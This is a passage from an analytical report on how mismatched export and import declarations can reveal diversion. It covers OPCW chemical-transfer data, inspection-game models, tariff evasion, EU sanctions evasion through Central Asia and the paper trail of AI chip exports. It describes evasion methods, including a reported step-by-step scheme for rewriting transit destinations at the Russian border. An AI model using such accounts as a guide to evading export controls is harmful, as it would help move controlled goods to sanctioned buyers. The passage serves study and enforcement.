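| Year of trade | Declared transfers | Above the threshold | With a mismatch | Mismatch rate | States involved in mismatches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
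| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71.1% | 92 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 70.9% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70.3% | 89 |

The mismatch rate was almost the same in 2023 as in 2019. The OPCW counted 567 mismatches in 2023, and the 2019 rate would have produced 574. The Stimson Center described the rates before 2019 as consistent with the 2019 rate.

A "transfer" in these counts appears to mean a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, since that is what governments declare for these schedules. The 70% mismatch rate therefore applies to yearly totals, not individual shipments. If two countries trade a chemical 12 times a year, and each shipment has a 10% chance of an error large enough to matter, their totals will disagree about 72% of the time, unless the errors cancel out. The number of shipments behind each total isn't public, but a modest error rate per shipment could produce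 most of the mismatches.

The annual reports give the number of mismatches but not their size. For 2023, members declared transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. The 567 mismatches could involve a small or large fraction of that trade.

Reports on Schedule 1 chemicals match far more often. Both sides notified and declared nine of the ten transfers in 2022 and 28 of the 29 in 2023. In each year, only the receiving state reported the remaining transfer. Reporting each shipment separately probably helps, and advance notice gives the two governments a reason to talk before the shipment. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the other schedules, because officials have few Schedule 1 transfers to follow and the OPCW counts whether both sides reported them without saying whether the quantities agreed.

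### Where the mismatches come from

The OPCW has named many causes of mismatches but has not published how often each occurs. According to its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017), the Secretariat reviewed governments' explanations for the 2015 mismatches and found that the most common causes were differences in national rules and in how governments collect data. The OPCW's later guidance to governments also lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes, and these are much easier to correct than differences in national law.

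Some differences in national rules produce a mismatch every year without anyone breaking the convention. For example, one country may count mixtures above 10% and its partner only those above 30%, and the OPCW accepts both figures. For Schedule 3 and part B of Schedule 2, however, it treats a limit above 30% as an error that the government must correct.

Even two countries with the same weight threshold can declare different amounts. In one example from the OPCW, country A declares exports of 1.2 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, and country B declares imports of 2.6 tonnes for the same trade. Both use the one-tonne threshold, but they wrongly apply it to each company instead of to the country's whole trade. These figures could arise if one company in A exported 1.2 tonnes and two others exported 0.7 tonnes each, all to a single importer in B. The two smaller exporters would be below the threshold,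 so they wouldn't report their sales to A's government.

A single trade in a mixture can also produce three mismatches. In another of the OPCW's examples, A declares 58 tonnes of a mixture that has its own number in the standard register of chemicals. B declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. B's figures add up to 58, but the Secretariat records one mismatch for the mixture and one for each ingredient.

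Governments also take their figures from different records. In 2017 the Secretariat asked members whether they collected data from factories, traders, customs officers, end users or licences. If one government relies on licences, which record only planned shipments, and the other relies on customs entries, their totals can differ even if neither has made a mistake.

Transit and free zones add confusion over which country to name. In 2008, the members agreed to define imports and exports by the physical movement of the chemical and to leave out transit. Under this rule, if a trader in country T buys drums from A and sells them to B, and the drums never enter T, A declares an export to B, whatever address is on the invoice. The 2017 survey still included a question on when each country intended to adopt the rule.

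Customs officers had particular difficulty before 2017, because many of the chemicals shared a code with other goods. Phosgene, phosphorus trichloride and five other Schedule 3 chemicals came under a single six-digit code. In January 2017, new codes from the World Customs Organization took effect for the 33 most traded chemicals in the schedules, though two of them, ethyldiethanolamine and methyldiethanolamine, still shared one. Less traded chemicals gained little. In the 2017 edition, methylphosphonic dichloride, an ingredient of nerve agents, had the same code as five other Schedule 2 chemicals. The new codes should make it easier to identify a chemical correctly, but the mismatch rate shows no clear effect from them.

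Some governments send no declaration. According to the OPCW, 124 member states took part in Schedule 3 trade in 2023, but only 102 submitted a declaration of past activities in 2024. At least 22 states therefore appear in the figures only because a trading partner named them, though some may have traded too little to owe a declaration. The gap was larger for the previous year, with 123 traders and 85 declarations. The mismatch rate fell by less than a percentage point between the two years, even though 17 more governments submitted declarations, assuming the OPCW counted them the same way. Missing declarations are unlikely to be the main cause of mismatches.

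Of the 102 declarations, 26 arrived after the deadline. Some governments may also lack the legal power to collect the figures. By the end of 2024, 29 of the 193 members had not yet reported passing laws to carry out the convention.

### How governments resolve a mismatch

The Secretariat sends the governments concerned a letter listing their mismatches, and each government replies on a spreadsheet. For each mismatch, it picks a cause from a menu, enters the quantity that the cause explains and gives a new total if necessary. What happens next depends on the choice:

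- **Drafting error, wrong chemical or wrong quantity:** by choosing one of these, the government agrees that the Secretariat may amend its declaration.
- **Shipment at the end of the year:** the declaration stays as it is, and the Secretariat subtracts the shipment from the mismatches in both years.
- **Lack of declaration:** the government acknowledges that it still has to submit one.
- **Not identified:** the government has checked its figures, found no error and stands by them.

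Cases where both governments choose "not identified" deserve the most attention from anyone looking for diversion, because both have checked their records and still disagree about how much crossed the border. The annual reports for 2023 and 2024 do not give the number of mismatches that ended this way or the number that the governments resolved. They mention only that the Secretariat continued to follow up.

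Some explanations are also easier for the Secretariat to test than others. If a government blames a mismatch on a shipment sent at the end of the year, the same quantity should appear in its partner's figures for the next year. A claim that someone typed 52 instead of 25 is harder to check, and the guidance doesn't require governments to send shipping papers as proof.

Confidentiality slows the exchange. A government that replies by ordinary email must identify each mismatch by a code and not name the other country. Diplomatic pouches, the traditional way to send classified papers, are slow. The OPCW has run a secure electronic system since 2014 and used it to send mismatch letters to 44 states in 2025, according to its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). But only 69 of the 193 members had registered for the system by April 2026.

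Members have been trying to reduce mismatches for years. A review conference in 2013 noted that mismatches were continuing and called for work on their causes, and in 2016 the members' annual conference asked for more attention to the problem. The survey and the new customs codes followed in 2017. In 2023 the OPCW trained customs officials in Africa, and in November 2024 officials from 128 member states met in The Hague to discuss the best ways to resolve mismatches (OPCW, 2025). The training and the meeting came too late to have much effect on the figures for 2023.

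Better software could catch some errors before a government submits its declaration, but progress has been slow. The OPCW released no new version of its declaration software in 2024, partly because too few governments wanted new features. It is also replacing the system it uses to process industry declarations, but has moved the expected completion date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. The 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) changed the forms to let governments report Schedule 3 totals in kilotonnes, which is convenient for large traders but gives officials another unit to confuse with kilograms and tonnes.

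The OPCW's last two annual reports discuss mismatches but mention none that led to a finding of diversion. No member requested a challenge inspection, the convention's short-notice procedure for investigating a suspected violation, in 2023 or 2024. But the lack of a public finding is weak evidence that no diversion took place, because the letters and replies are confidential and a government that discovers a theft through them may prefer to deal with it quietly.

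### What a mismatch says about diversion

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a mismatch should raise suspicion. The odds of diversion after a mismatch are the odds beforehand multiplied by this factor:

factor = share of diverted transfers that mismatch ÷ share of honest transfers that mismatch

Even if every diversion causes a mismatch, a mismatch raises the odds of diversion by a factor of only about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.71). This is because legitimate transfers should mismatch at close to the overall rate of 71%, since diverted transfers are presumably rare. If the Secretariat thought beforehand that one transfer in 1,000 involved diversion, a mismatch would raise its estimate to only about one in 710.

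The IAEA left about 1.2% of its nuclear shipment records from 1984 unmatched. At that rate, a mismatch would raise the suspicion of diversion by a factor of about 80, from the same starting point of one in 1,000 to about one in 13. An investigator could reasonably open a file on every mismatch.

However, the nuclear factor was calculated after analysts had matched most of the records by hand, while the chemical factor was calculated before governments had explained any mismatches. Software alone left about 73% of the 1984 nuclear records unmatched, which gives a factor of about 1.4, almost the same as for chemicals. The IAEA also compares single batches, while the OPCW compares yearly totals. Even so, the comparison suggests that a mismatch becomes useful evidence mainly through reconciliation.

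| Reports | Honest transfers that fail to match | Largest possible factor | Chance of diversion after a mismatch, if it was 1 in 1,000 before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals, before governments explain | 71% | 1.4 | 1 in 710 |
| Nuclear, 1984, after software only | 73% | 1.4 | 1 in 730 |
| Nuclear, 1984, after software and analysts | 1.2% | 80 | 1 in 13 |

A diversion may not cause a mismatch. The diverter may file a false receipt, or the yearly totals can happen to match despite the missing cargo. Suppose only half of all diversions cause a mismatch. Honest traders' chemical reports mismatch 71% of the time, so the factor for chemicals is 0.5 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.7, and a mismatch makes diversion slightly less likely. Matching reports would be more suspicious, with a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.29, or about 1.7. A mismatch is evidence of diversion only if diverters' reports mismatch more than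 71% of the time.

Reconciliation could change this considerably. If governments found the true cause of 95% of the honest mismatches, only about 3.6% of honest transfers would remain unexplained. The factor for an unexplained mismatch could then reach 28, provided no diverter had succeeded with a false excuse. If half of the diverters had, the factor would fall to 14, which is still ten times the factor for a mismatch nobody has looked into.

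## What exporters and importers gain by misreporting

Exporters and importers often have different motives for misreporting, so a lie that pays for one side may bring the other no benefit.

| False report | What the reporter may gain | What an honest report from the other side would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exporter hides a sale. | It can supply a buyer for whom its government would refuse a licence. | An import without an export |
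| The exporter invents a sale or overstates a real one. | It can account for material that someone diverted at home. | An export without an import, or a smaller import |
| The exporter names a false destination. | It gets the goods past a ban on selling to the real buyer. | An export without an import in the country it named |
| The importer hides an arrival. | It builds a secret stock or avoids import duty. | An export without an import |
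| The importer confirms goods that went elsewhere. | It earns a fee from the diverter, and nobody looks for the goods. | Nothing, if the exporter believed they arrived |
| Either side misstates the type, amount or value. | It pays less tax or stays below a control threshold. | Two reports that differ |

Someone who steals from a plant that keeps careful accounts can hide the theft by inventing or overstating an export. If staff secretly remove 10 kg of uranium, the books show 10 kg more than the stores contain. The staff can balance the books by adding 10 kg to the declared weight of the next export. This fails if the receiving plant weighs the material itself.

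### Firms, officials and governments

Firms mostly lie on trade declarations for money. In *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, Lefebvre (2026) found that the bans' direct cost to French exporters was limited overall but fell heavily on a few sectors and firms. Those firms have the most to gain from disguising a sale. Others may lie only to save tax, with no interest in where the goods end up.

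An official may take a bribe to stamp a false receipt, or may ignore a mismatch to avoid work. Spengler (2014) modelled an inspector facing a client (here, the firm) and an official who might collude, and found that higher penalties on corrupt clients could make corruption more likely. This may be because an inspector who can rely on heavy penalties checks less often, so the official is also less likely to be caught.

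A government may hide imports from the IAEA to keep a weapons programme secret, as Iran and Libya did. It may also tolerate smuggling by its own traders, and have little reason to investigate them, because the trade brings in income. The Kyrgyz Republic and Armenia became routes for Western goods to Russia after 2022. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) estimates that the additional trade from advanced economies in 2022 equalled 8 to 11% of the two countries' GDP, and notes that handling these goods would have contributed sizeably to both economies.

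Who can punish a false report also depends on who is lying. An honest government can fine a firm or dismiss an official, but only other governments can penalize a government that files a false report itself.

### When honesty pays

An exporter or importer who cares only about money will report honestly if:

chance that the other side reports truthfully × chance that someone pursues the mismatch × penalty > gain from lying

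Suppose an exporter can gain $200,000 by selling chemicals to a forbidden buyer while naming an innocent company in country B as the recipient. There is a 95% chance that B's side truthfully reports no delivery. The authorities successfully pursue half of all mismatches, and the total penalty, including the lost profit, is $1 million. The expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $475,000, so the lie doesn't pay. Changing any one of the three factors can reverse the result:

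| Situation | Other side truthful | Mismatch pursued | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does lying pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent importer, active follow-up | 95% | 50% | $1 million | $475,000 | No |
| Importer usually colludes | 10% | 50% | $1 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| Weak follow-up | 95% | 10% | $1 million | $95,000 | Yes |
| Weak follow-up, triple penalty | 95% | 10% | $3 million | $285,000 | No |
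| Front company with few assets | 95% | 50% | $50,000 | $23,750 | Yes |

Heavier penalties can make up for weak follow-up only if the authorities can collect them. A front company with few assets can lose only those assets, however large a penalty the law allows.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they use up investigators' time. The OPCW counted 567 mismatches in chemical trade for 2023. If investigators could examine 50 cases thoroughly each year, they would cover about 9% of them, and the exporter in the example would profit from lying. If better record-keeping cut the number of mismatches to 100, the same investigators could examine half, and the exporter would earn more by reporting honestly.

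Collusion is harder to prevent because the two declarations match. Suppose the importer in B would face a $500,000 penalty for a false receipt, and the only remaining risk is a 5% chance that an inspector visits and finds no drums. The expected penalties are $50,000 for the exporter and $25,000 for the importer. That leaves $125,000 of the $200,000 gain for them to share, so the exporter can easily afford a bribe. To make the scheme unprofitable, inspectors would have to catch more than 13% of these falsely reported deliveries ($200,000 gain ÷ $1.5 million in combined penalties), without any mismatch in the paperwork to prompt a visit.

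### What inspection games add

Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned some of the first work on it. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule and wants to avoid being caught. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derived a condition for a state under an arms control treaty:

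p × b > (1 − p) × d

Here p is the chance of detection, b is what the state loses if caught, and d is what it gains if not caught. This is the same rule as above, except that b excludes the lost gain. The exporter in the example gains $200,000 if he succeeds and ends up $800,000 worse off if caught, so he will be honest if the chance of detection is above 20%.

According to Avenhaus and Markin (1986), in *International Atomic Energy Agency Safeguards*, the IAEA aimed much higher, for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity in time, although it didn't always hold to that figure. At 90%, a state can expect to gain from cheating only if success is worth more than nine times the loss from being caught, b. But the IAEA can't impose that loss itself and relies on other states to impose political and economic sanctions. If a state expects no sanctions, b is close to zero,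 and even near-certain detection won't deter it.

Avenhaus then added false alarms to the model and let the inspector decide whether to check at all. Always obeying the rules is then no longer a stable strategy. If everyone obeyed, checking would bring the inspector only false alarms, so he would stop, and cheating would become safe. In the stable outcome that Avenhaus found, the state cheats with probability q, where:

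1/q = 1 + (benefit of catching a violation ÷ cost of a false alarm) × (chance of detection ÷ false alarm rate)

Suppose an inspector values catching a violation 100 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, and a check detects 90% of violations. If the false alarm rate is 5%, the state cheats about once in 1,800 opportunities. At 71%, the mismatch rate for chemicals in 2019, it cheats about once in 128. In this model, a heavier penalty for cheating lets the inspector check less often but doesn't change how often the state cheats.

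An inspector can avoid this outcome by committing to a policy in advance. In another version of the game, he always checks and credibly announces how many false alarms he will accept to catch violations. If he accepts enough, the state's best response is to obey. For matched declarations, an equivalent would be a rule requiring someone to investigate every mismatch above a certain size, even when it is probably a typing error.

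The commitment works only while the inspector can still carry it out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover, and an inspected party who counts the visits. If the inspector has committed to his strategy, the inspected party acts legally as long as visits remain. Likewise, a trader who knew that the authorities had used up their year's inquiries by October could safely misreport in November.

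In Avenhaus's model, a violator also gains more the longer the violation goes undetected. Suppose a diverter earns $1 million a year and loses $500,000 when caught. He ends up about $333,000 worse off if matching exposes him after two months, but $750,000 better off if it takes 15 months, roughly the longest wait for a chemical export declaration. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses a stricter model, in which detection meets the treaty's aims only if it comes within a critical time.

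Such models can predict an inspector's best policy more accurately than they predict its results. Avenhaus also calculated how often Munich's public transport should check tickets. The best frequency is the fare divided by the fine, and the city's actual frequency was close to that. Income from fines should have covered the cost of the checks, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that it covered only about half. Avenhaus suggested that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. Smugglers can likewise learn which goods and routes the authorities examine, and use others.

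### Evidence from import taxes

These predictions are hard to test on weapons smuggling because nobody outside the trade knows the profits. For ordinary importers, part of the gain from lying is public because it depends on the tax rate. Economists therefore study the mirror gap, the difference between the exports one country records to a partner and the imports the partner records from it.

Jagdish Bhagwati made an early comparison of this kind in 1964, using Turkey's imports. For some goods, Turkey recorded lower values than its trading partners reported sending, even though import values normally include freight and so should have been higher. Bhagwati took the gap as a sign that importers were understating prices to save duty, but bad record-keeping could also have this effect.

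Fisman and Wei later dealt with that problem in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2003) by testing whether the gap was larger for products with a higher total import tax (the tariff plus value-added tax). They compared Hong Kong's reported exports to mainland China in 1998 with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. Of 5,113 product categories, they kept 1,663, dropping those with missing figures, uneven tax rates or almost no direct exports from Hong Kong.

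The gap between Hong Kong's reported exports and China's recorded imports widened by about 3% for each additional percentage point of tax. Suppose Hong Kong reports exporting $100 of a product taxed at 30%, and China records $80 of imports and collects $24. If the tax rises to 40% and Hong Kong's reported exports stay the same, China's recorded imports fall to about $60, so it still collects about $24. Fisman and Wei concluded that China's average import tax, 36%, was already so high that raising it would reduce revenue.

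Most of the effect came from products taxed above the median rate of 34%. At low rates, a higher tax hardly changed the gap. Fisman and Wei suggested that evasion may have a fixed cost, so importers start cheating only when the saving is large enough, as the honesty condition predicts. China had executed some importers and customs officials for tariff evasion, but evasion continued, which suggests that many importers thought they were unlikely to be caught.

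Importers also lied about what the goods were. The gap was larger when they could relabel goods as similar products with a lower tax. In 1996, tax rates within narrow groups of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. After China introduced uniform furniture rates in 1997, that difference shrank to about 3%. For one group of machine tools, the tariff depended mainly on whether the machine was numerically controlled. Someone evading export controls has a similar reason to describe a precision machine as a simpler one.

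Fisman and Wei found strong evidence that importers mislabelled goods and weaker evidence that they understated prices. After accounting for mislabelling, Fisman and Wei found no evidence that importers understated total quantities, so counting crates would have missed much of this fraud. For weapons controls, the physical description of the goods matters more than the price, because a diverter may pay full tax on a falsely described machine.

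Two further tests support the tax explanation. Many goods entered China tariff-free under exemptions, and a higher official rate had no effect on the gap for fully exempt products. Fisman and Wei also compared 1997 with 1998, when tax rates in their sample fell by 5.6 percentage points on average, and the gap again changed with the tax rate. These results are good evidence that importers misreport more when they gain more from it, but they don't show which shipments involved fraud.

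Traders also seem to choose routes that make lying easier. In *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005) studied goods that could reach mainland China either directly or through Hong Kong. The share sent through Hong Kong was higher for products with higher Chinese tariffs, and it rose when a product's tariff increased, although the detour brought no legal tax saving. They concluded that traders used Hong Kong partly because it made tariffs easier to evade.

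### Why honest countries have mirror gaps

Mirror gaps have many of the same innocent causes as mismatches between individual reports, plus some that arise from how goods are valued at customs. The most regular is that exporters usually record the value of goods as they leave port, while importers add insurance and transport. If goods worth $100 cost $8 to insure and ship, the two countries correctly record $100 and $108. Customs services also tend to record imports more carefully than exports, because they collect tax on imports. Importing countries therefore normally report the higher figure.

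Freight charges can hide fraud. An exporting country may record a cargo at its $100 price, while the importing country adds $8 for freight and records $108. If the importer understates the price by $8, both countries record $100.

Re-exports can create far larger errors. In 1998 Hong Kong's indirect exports to China, such as American goods passing through, were more than five times its direct exports. China should have recorded the American goods as imports from the United States, but its customs officers sometimes attributed them to Hong Kong. As a result, the average gap in Fisman and Wei's sample was negative, meaning that China typically recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded as direct exports. Using that average to measure evasion would have given a negative amount. The average rose above zero when Fisman and Wei left out the half of products with the most re-exports.

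Freight costs and misattributed re-exports also create gaps between exporters' and importers' figures, so critics such as the economist Volker Nitsch object to estimates that treat the whole gap as illicit trade. Earlier researchers had generally treated the differences between Hong Kong's and China's figures as measurement error. The critics' objection is sound for a total taken from a single year. It is much weaker when the gap rises and falls with the gain from misreporting, because freight costs and misattributed re-exports are unlikely to vary with tax rates. It is also weaker if a gap suddenly widens after a new export ban.

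### European exports that never reached the Caucasus or Central Asia

The European Union banned a wide range of exports to Russia in February and March 2022, but at first trucks could still carry those goods across Russia to other countries. Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic were convenient destinations to declare, because they belong to a customs union with Russia and much of their trade with Europe crosses Russian territory.

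IStories' *Western Companies Supply Russia with Billions of Dollars Worth of Goods* (2024) describes how the fraud works, based on Russian customs records and an employee of an importing company:

1. A company in a country such as Kazakhstan or China orders goods from Europe and arranges transport through Russia.
2. The truck leaves the EU with transit papers, so European customs officers see a legal destination.
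3. Between the two border posts, the driver crosses out "Kazakhstan, Almaty" as the place of delivery and writes "Russia, Moscow".
4. He gives officials on the other side a letter in which the customer changes the destination, as an international road transport convention of 1956 allows.
5. A Russian company imports the goods, and the original customer appears in the Russian records as the sender.

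The employee estimated that sending a 20-tonne truck from Poland to Russia this way cost about $5,500, compared with about $11,000 through Turkey. The scheme therefore saved money as well as avoiding the ban. One user, the Russian microelectronics supplier Kvazar, imported about $10 million of goods directly from the EU in 2023, all through Finnish customs. About $5.8 million of these goods arrived after the United States imposed sanctions on the company.

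The European exporter may not know that the destination has changed. The declared destination's report is often truthful, since nothing arrives and its customs service records no import, but nobody pursues the mismatch. No authority routinely compares each export with an arrival in Almaty, and the published statistics show only totals, often months later.

Chupilkin and colleagues measured the missing trade by comparing the exports that EU countries and Britain reported to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic with the imports those three countries recorded. The two sets of figures were close between 2017 and 2021. In 2022 the ratio of imports to exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. More than $2 billion of trade went missing in each of those two years.

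In 2022, most of the reported exports of some products were missing from the importing countries' records. Before the war in Ukraine, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic recorded imports of one class of vehicle parts equal to 89–110% of what the EU and Britain reported sending them. In 2022, that share was 30%. For some engine parts, it fell from 95% in 2021 to 17% in 2022.

Freight, late recording and ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain why the ratio fell when sanctions began. It fell by about 30% more for sanctioned industrial goods than for goods without sanctions, and by 18% more for dual-use goods. For other neutral neighbours of the customs union, it fell by only about 6%, perhaps because customs officers record goods leaving the union at those borders. EU trade with India, which does not border the union, showed no significant increase in missing goods.

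Journalists have made similar comparisons. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *FT* (2023) reports a Financial Times analysis of dual-use goods, and Today in the Markets reprints an analysis of EU trade with Kazakhstan. IStories compared EU exports of machinery, electrical goods and vehicles with the imports of nine countries in the region.

| Source | Exports compared | Missing | Missing in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
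| Chupilkin and colleagues | EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic | More than $2 billion a year in 2022 and 2023 | Close to zero |
| Novaya Gazeta Europe | EU dual-use goods to the same three countries | More than $1 billion in 2022 | Not given |
| Today in the Markets | All EU exports to Kazakhstan | $2.9 billion in the first year of the war | $450 million |
| IStories | EU machinery, electrical goods and vehicles to nine countries | About $5 billion in 2023 | Almost $2.5 billion |

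The IStories estimate is the largest but the weakest evidence of a change. About 40% of the exports were already missing in 2021, compared with about 36% in 2023. The nine countries it covers include Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, which publish no detailed import data, according to Chupilkin and colleagues. Exports to those two countries could look missing even if they arrived.

Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, cautioned in the Kazakhstan analysis that export and import records never agree exactly, but she thought the sudden surge in the gap showed something real. She said that some of the goods did reach Kazakhstan, while other cases were clearly sanctions evasion.

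### How much of the banned trade continued

Chupilkin and colleagues estimated that about 50 to 60% of the suspicious trade through the three countries may never have reached them. The rest probably arrived and then went on to Russia. The resale should appear in trade records as a separate export to Russia, but checks inside the customs union are light and the records are probably incomplete. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risk, notes that Kazakhstan's imports from the EU rose by nearly 70% while its recorded exports to Russia rose by only 14%.

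Estimates of how much these routes helped Russia differ widely. Chupilkin and colleagues found that trade through the three countries replaced less than 10% of the sanctioned goods that the EU and Britain had stopped selling to Russia directly. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), which the EBRD says appeared in the European Economic Review in 2026, gives the same range. *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* (Brookings, 2024) estimated that the routes offset at least half of the fall in direct Western exports.

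The two estimates cover different trade. Brookings looked at the rise in exports to the region from all countries and named China and Turkey as by far the largest non-Western sources. Chupilkin and colleagues counted only goods from Western countries, so their figure is a better guide to how much European equipment got through. Brookings also found that recent Czech and Hungarian exports to Kyrgyzstan hardly appear in Kyrgyz import data, which fits the scheme at the Russian border.

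Using Russian customs data, Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found that Russia's imports of sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 60%, while its imports of the same products from all countries fell by 31%. Other suppliers and indirect routes therefore replaced much, but not all, of the lost trade. Replacing even a small share can matter if it includes parts that Russia cannot buy elsewhere. For more than 450 product lines, the increase in exports to the three countries was more than half as large as the drop in direct exports to Russia.

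These traders seem to have gained more from declaring a false destination than from declaring a false description. The EU's sanctions covered X-ray machines for non-medical uses but exempted dental ones, for example, so an exporter could have labeled a banned machine as dental. Chupilkin and colleagues looked for this kind of mislabeling and found no sign that it was important overall. This differs from the evidence on Chinese tariffs, probably because a trader who declared a false destination could ship any banned product without disguising it.

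Traders could also get around the rules by keeping declared prices below a limit. The EU banned exports to Russia of most luxury clothing only above €300 an item, mobile phones above €750 and pianos above €1,500. The average value of luxury goods that the EU exported to Russia fell by about 30% relative to what earlier trends suggested. Traders may have legally switched to cheaper items or declared false prices just below the limits, and the trade figures don't distinguish between the two.

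Banks provided a partial check that customs services did not. Buyers of some products often pay by letter of credit, in which banks in both countries guarantee the payment and must check the customers. The unusual rise in sanctioned exports to the three countries was substantially smaller for these products. The risk of a large fine gives banks a reason to question a deal even when the buyer and seller agree on it.

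### Enforcement since 2023

In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and in June it extended the ban to industrial goods. After the first ban, the missing trade in dual-use goods fell somewhat relative to other goods. Chupilkin and colleagues concluded that the ban made the scheme riskier but did not end it. The EU could ban all transit through Russia, but that would also hurt honest importers in landlocked countries such as Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic, which have few other land routes to Europe.

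National authorities have acted against some traders. Lithuanian customs said it would check carriers' documents more closely and stop suspicious loads. The authorities later raided a Lithuanian logistics company and seized cash, weapons and about $1.75 million in goods, according to local reports cited by Kharon. Portugal's exports to Kyrgyzstan rose from €200,000 in 2021 to nearly €6 million by 2025. Portuguese prosecutors have opened more than 20 investigations and frozen about €25 million, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

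These sums are small beside the billions of dollars in missing trade. Frozen money and open investigations are not yet penalties, and a European court may have no power over a buyer in Central Asia. The chance of punishment has risen, but the published cases can't be used to estimate whether the expected penalty now exceeds the gain from misreporting.

The EU has also moved from punishing firms to restricting a whole country. According to Kharon, it banned exports to Kyrgyzstan of metal-cutting machines and of electronic components usable in field communications and drone guidance. The ban avoids the need to prove where each machine went, but it also stops sales to honest Kyrgyz factories and doesn't cover goods sold to a neighbouring country instead.

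Traders have adapted to sanctions before. Euromaidan Press reports that EU sanctions disrupted some Russian defence plants in early 2025, but that routes for evading the sanctions reopened within months. In May 2026, bne IntelliNews described a report that found Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had increased exports of some high-priority goods to Russia in 2025. High-priority goods include electronic components, ball bearings and automated machine tools.

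Export control specialist Eric Woods told IStories that false transit was the hardest kind of import to detect, because someone in the country of delivery has to check whether the goods arrived. A receipt from that country would help only if its authorities reported honestly. Kharon quotes a suspicion that the Kyrgyz government is trying to cover up smuggling to Russia. If so, asking Kyrgyz officials to confirm each delivery could turn the present mismatches into false matches.

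## How AI chips are exported, recorded and diverted now

Buyers usually receive AI chips inside servers. The chips cross borders with the same kinds of customs papers as the European goods that went missing on the way to Central Asia. Each crossing creates an export record in one country and an import record in another. No authority routinely compares the two records, and neither normally identifies the individual chips.

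### One chip's route to a data centre

Suppose a company renting space in a Malaysian data centre buys servers containing chips from Nvidia, the leading American supplier. Nvidia designs the chips, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan. In this example, a factory in the United States builds the eight-chip servers, and a distributor in Singapore resells them. Other servers take shorter routes because many factories in Taiwan build complete servers.

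| Step | Records | Who holds them | Does anyone compare them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC makes and packages the chip | Production and delivery records | TSMC and Nvidia | Yes, the two companies, to settle their bills |
| Taiwan to the American server factory | Taiwanese export declaration, US import entry | The two customs services | Not routinely |
| United States to Singapore | US export filing and any licence, Singapore import permit | US agencies, Singapore Customs | Only when an official checks a particular shipment |
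| Singapore to Malaysia | Singapore export permit, Malaysian import declaration | The two customs services | Not routinely |
| Installation | Delivery note, equipment inventory | Distributor, tenant, perhaps the building's operator | Sometimes, if the seller audits its customer |

The US export filing is the most detailed of the government records. It lists the recipient, destination, quantity, value and export control category. Exporters must also enter the vehicle identification number of a used car, but they don't have to enter the serial number of a server, so the two countries' records would still match if someone swapped the servers for cheaper ones on the way.

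Manufacturers keep serial numbers for repairs and warranties, but governments usually see company records only when they ask for them. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), they asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.

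The country on an invoice can also differ from the country that receives the goods. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18% of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but said that shipments there made up less than 2%. Many customers handled their invoices in Singapore and had the goods sent elsewhere. Comparing Nvidia's sales by billing address with Singapore's imports would therefore show a gap of billions of dollars even if no goods had been stolen.

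### Why customs codes don't identify the chips

A complete server normally gets the six-digit international customs code for data-processing units, which covers both a $5,000 office server and a $300,000 machine with eight AI chips. Because the chips are part of the server, nobody declares them separately. A chip shipped on its own gets a code for processors and controllers, which also covers the cheap ones in household appliances. A circuit board carrying AI chips may share its code with ordinary computer parts.

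The declared value is a better clue, but only if the cargo isn't mixed. A hundred AI servers at $300,000 each are easy to spot. If the same entry also includes 900 office servers at $5,000 each, the average falls to $34,500 per server, which could also be the price of a high-end conventional server.

Exporters in the United States must also give the American control category, such as 4A090 for certain AI servers. The importing country's form need not include that category, so the most useful field in the export declaration may have no match in the import declaration. Some countries add digits to the international code, but these digits can differ between countries.

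### American licence rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, replaced much of its AI chip policy with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing limits through data centres in third countries. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

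Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), both guides for companies, describe the main duties for exporters of advanced AI chips:

- **China and other countries under US arms embargoes:** the exporter needs a licence. The rule also restores licensing for further countries that raise national security or missile concerns.
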